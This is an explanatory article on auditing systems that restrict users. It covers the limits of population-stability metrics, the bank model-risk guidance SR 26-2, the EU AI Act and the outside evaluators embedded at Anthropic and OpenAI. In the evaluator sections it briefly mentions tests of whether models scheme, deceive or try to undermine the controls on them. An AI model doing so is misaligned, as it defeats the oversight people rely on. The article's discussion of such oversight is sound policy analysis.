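The PSI is even less sensitive when flags are rare. In the example of a service with a million users, the detector flags 10,890 people, or about 1.1%. If that number doubled, the PSI would be 0.008. The number flagged would have to rise about sixfold, to 65,000, before the PSI reached 0.1.

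This isn't a flaw for a lender that wants to know whether its whole mix of applicants has changed. But a company that restricts only the people in one small band would do better to set an alarm on how many it restricts. If users behave independently, chance would rarely move the count of 10,890 by more than about 200, so an increase of 1,000 would be worth investigating.

Neither alarm shows whether the flags are right. If the number of flagged users doubled because the model flagged 10,890 more harmless people, precision would fall from 8.3% to 4.1%. If the added users were all attackers, it would rise to 54%. The index is 0.008 in both cases. Reviewers who checked a random sample of 1,000 flagged users, and could tell which were malicious, would find about 41 malicious users in the first case and 541 in the second.

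The index can also stay at zero while a model gets worse. In a recession, people with the same credit files as before may default more often, and the lender will see this only in their repayments.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text is much shorter. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, goes through the changes. These matter most for scoring:

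| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of validation | Design, monitoring and outcomes | The same three, in less detail |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
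| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Overrides and parallel tests of old and new versions | Specific advice | None |
| Banks it is most relevant to | Over $1 billion in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

Regulators had a reasonable case for loosening the guidance. According to Orrick, banks and the OCC thought that people were applying it more rigidly than intended, especially at small community banks. A small bank with one purchased scorecard may learn little from a full validation every year. Dropping the advice on overrides is harder to defend, since a bank can easily count overrides and they often show what the model gets wrong.

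The new guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says, slightly more cautiously, that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism. The agencies can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance.

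The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". A neural network that scores card payments is still covered, but a language model that reads loan applications isn't. A handwritten fraud rule such as "block any purchase on a second continent within an hour" probably isn't covered either. The agencies expect banks to control such tools through their general risk management.

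The tools that are hardest to test therefore have the least specific guidance. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a spring OCC report, which says banks may extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions" while methods for validating them are still developing. The agencies have promised a formal request for information about banks' use of AI. In June, The Daily Record (2026) reported that regulators were trying to find out how banks were coping with fast-changing systems such as Anthropic's Mythos.

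### What the guidance didn't prevent

Large banks still made serious modelling errors after the stricter 2011 guidance. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades whose risk it had measured with a new model. A spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank dropped the model within months.

Wells Fargo took much longer to deal with an error that hurt its customers. In 2018 it disclosed a miscalculation, dating back to 2010, in its software for assessing struggling mortgage borrowers. Because of the error, the bank denied or failed to offer easier terms to about 870 people who qualified, and it foreclosed on about 545 of them. JPMorgan's error showed up in its own losses, but the borrowers Wells Fargo wrongly turned down had no way to see the calculation.

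The guidance gives banks little reason to look for wrongful refusals. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and the 2011 text emphasised losses, bad business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. A wrongful refusal therefore matters mainly for the harm it does to the bank. Blattner and Nelson found that American credit scores were less accurate for people with thin credit files. A score with that flaw could still pass validation if the bank's losses stayed within the expected range. Fair-lending law is supposed to protect those applicants, but it no longer includes a federal effects test.

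### Credit scores under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to protecting the person being scored. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The makers of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and logs, and allow for human oversight. Many lenders will also have to assess how a system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Applicants who are refused will be able to ask what part the system played in the decision.

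These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the maker of a credit-scoring system will generally certify its own compliance, without an outside body testing the score.

The credit-scoring category also exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it applies whether the bank declines one payment or closes an account as a result.

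Nothing on the high-risk list obviously covers a detector that restricts a chatbot's users, since it is neither a credit score nor a financial fraud system. The Digital Services Act may provide more oversight. A service designated as very large, as ChatGPT now is, must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the act requires companies to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. But the auditors check whether the company complies with the act, and how far the act covers private chats is still unsettled.

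### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies have no clear legal duty to disclose how well their restrictions on users work, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a false positive rate for these restrictions or said how many users are under them.

Both companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited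 it.

So far, METR has looked at other dangers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing whether a company's models are misaligned, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the third. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions.

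Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under weaker terms. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, but the review had no redactions. An evaluator therefore needs more than the right to publish, because readers can't check a conclusion whose evidence is missing.

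Anthropic also has an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes testing the models' safeguards. That could include measuring how often a filter blocks harmless people, but Anthropic doesn't mention this. It acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

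OpenAI named four groups in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably a later test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour |

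None of these is about wrongly restricted users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which leaves out use by the public. Earlier outside tests had a similar emphasis. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists tests of GPT-5 for long-running autonomy, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking.

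These priorities are understandable, since a model that escapes human control could do far more damage than a mistaken filter. But as a result, nobody outside either company is known to be measuring how often that company restricts the wrong person.

The terms of the OpenAI pilot would also limit an audit of user restrictions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, which helps its independence, and it can take disputes over access or redactions to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. But its published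 terms don't let it stop OpenAI from using something it finds faulty. Under the 2011 guidance, by contrast, validators were supposed to have enough authority to get a bad model fixed.

Some of the terms would be worth copying. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole but less necessary for an error rate, which an attacker can hardly use.

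### What an auditor would need to measure

An audit of user-level safety adjustment would need at least these measurements, taken separately for each type of restriction:

| Measurement | How to get it |
|---|---|
| People under restriction, and new restrictions each week | Company logs |
| Share of restrictions that are mistakes | Review of a random sample by people who don't know the original verdict |
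| Share of harmless users restricted | Estimated mistakes divided by the number of harmless users |
| Malicious users missed | Test accounts run by the auditor, plus later investigations of real attacks |
| Differences between groups | Matched-user tests and volunteers |
| Length of restrictions | Start and end dates, including restrictions still in force |
| Accuracy of safety notes | Comparison of a sample of notes with the original conversations |
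| Working of appeals | Response times, reversals, and the share of appeals a person reads |
| Harm prevented | Random trials on low-risk topics |
| Effect of each update | Dated records of every detector version and cut-off |

The auditor should count accounts that spammers create in bulk separately, because they could hide a high error rate among other users.

Auditors can easily misjudge how long restrictions last. Suppose 100 restrictions begin every week, of which 90 last one week and ten last 50 weeks. An auditor who follows the new ones will find that 90% end within a week. But at any moment about 590 people are under restriction, and 500 of them are under one of the long ones. The auditor should therefore report both the share of new restrictions that are long, here 10%, and their share of the total time people spend restricted, here about 85%.

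The random review is the most important item. It is also the most intrusive, because somebody has to read private conversations. An auditor could do this on the company's premises and publish only the totals. Anthropic's redaction rights cover customer data, but a statement that 60 of 1,000 restrictions were mistakes reveals nothing about any customer. The company could also ask restricted users for their consent. Innocent users would probably be more likely to agree, so the auditor would have to report how many users agreed and how many refused, and treat the result as an estimate for volunteers only.
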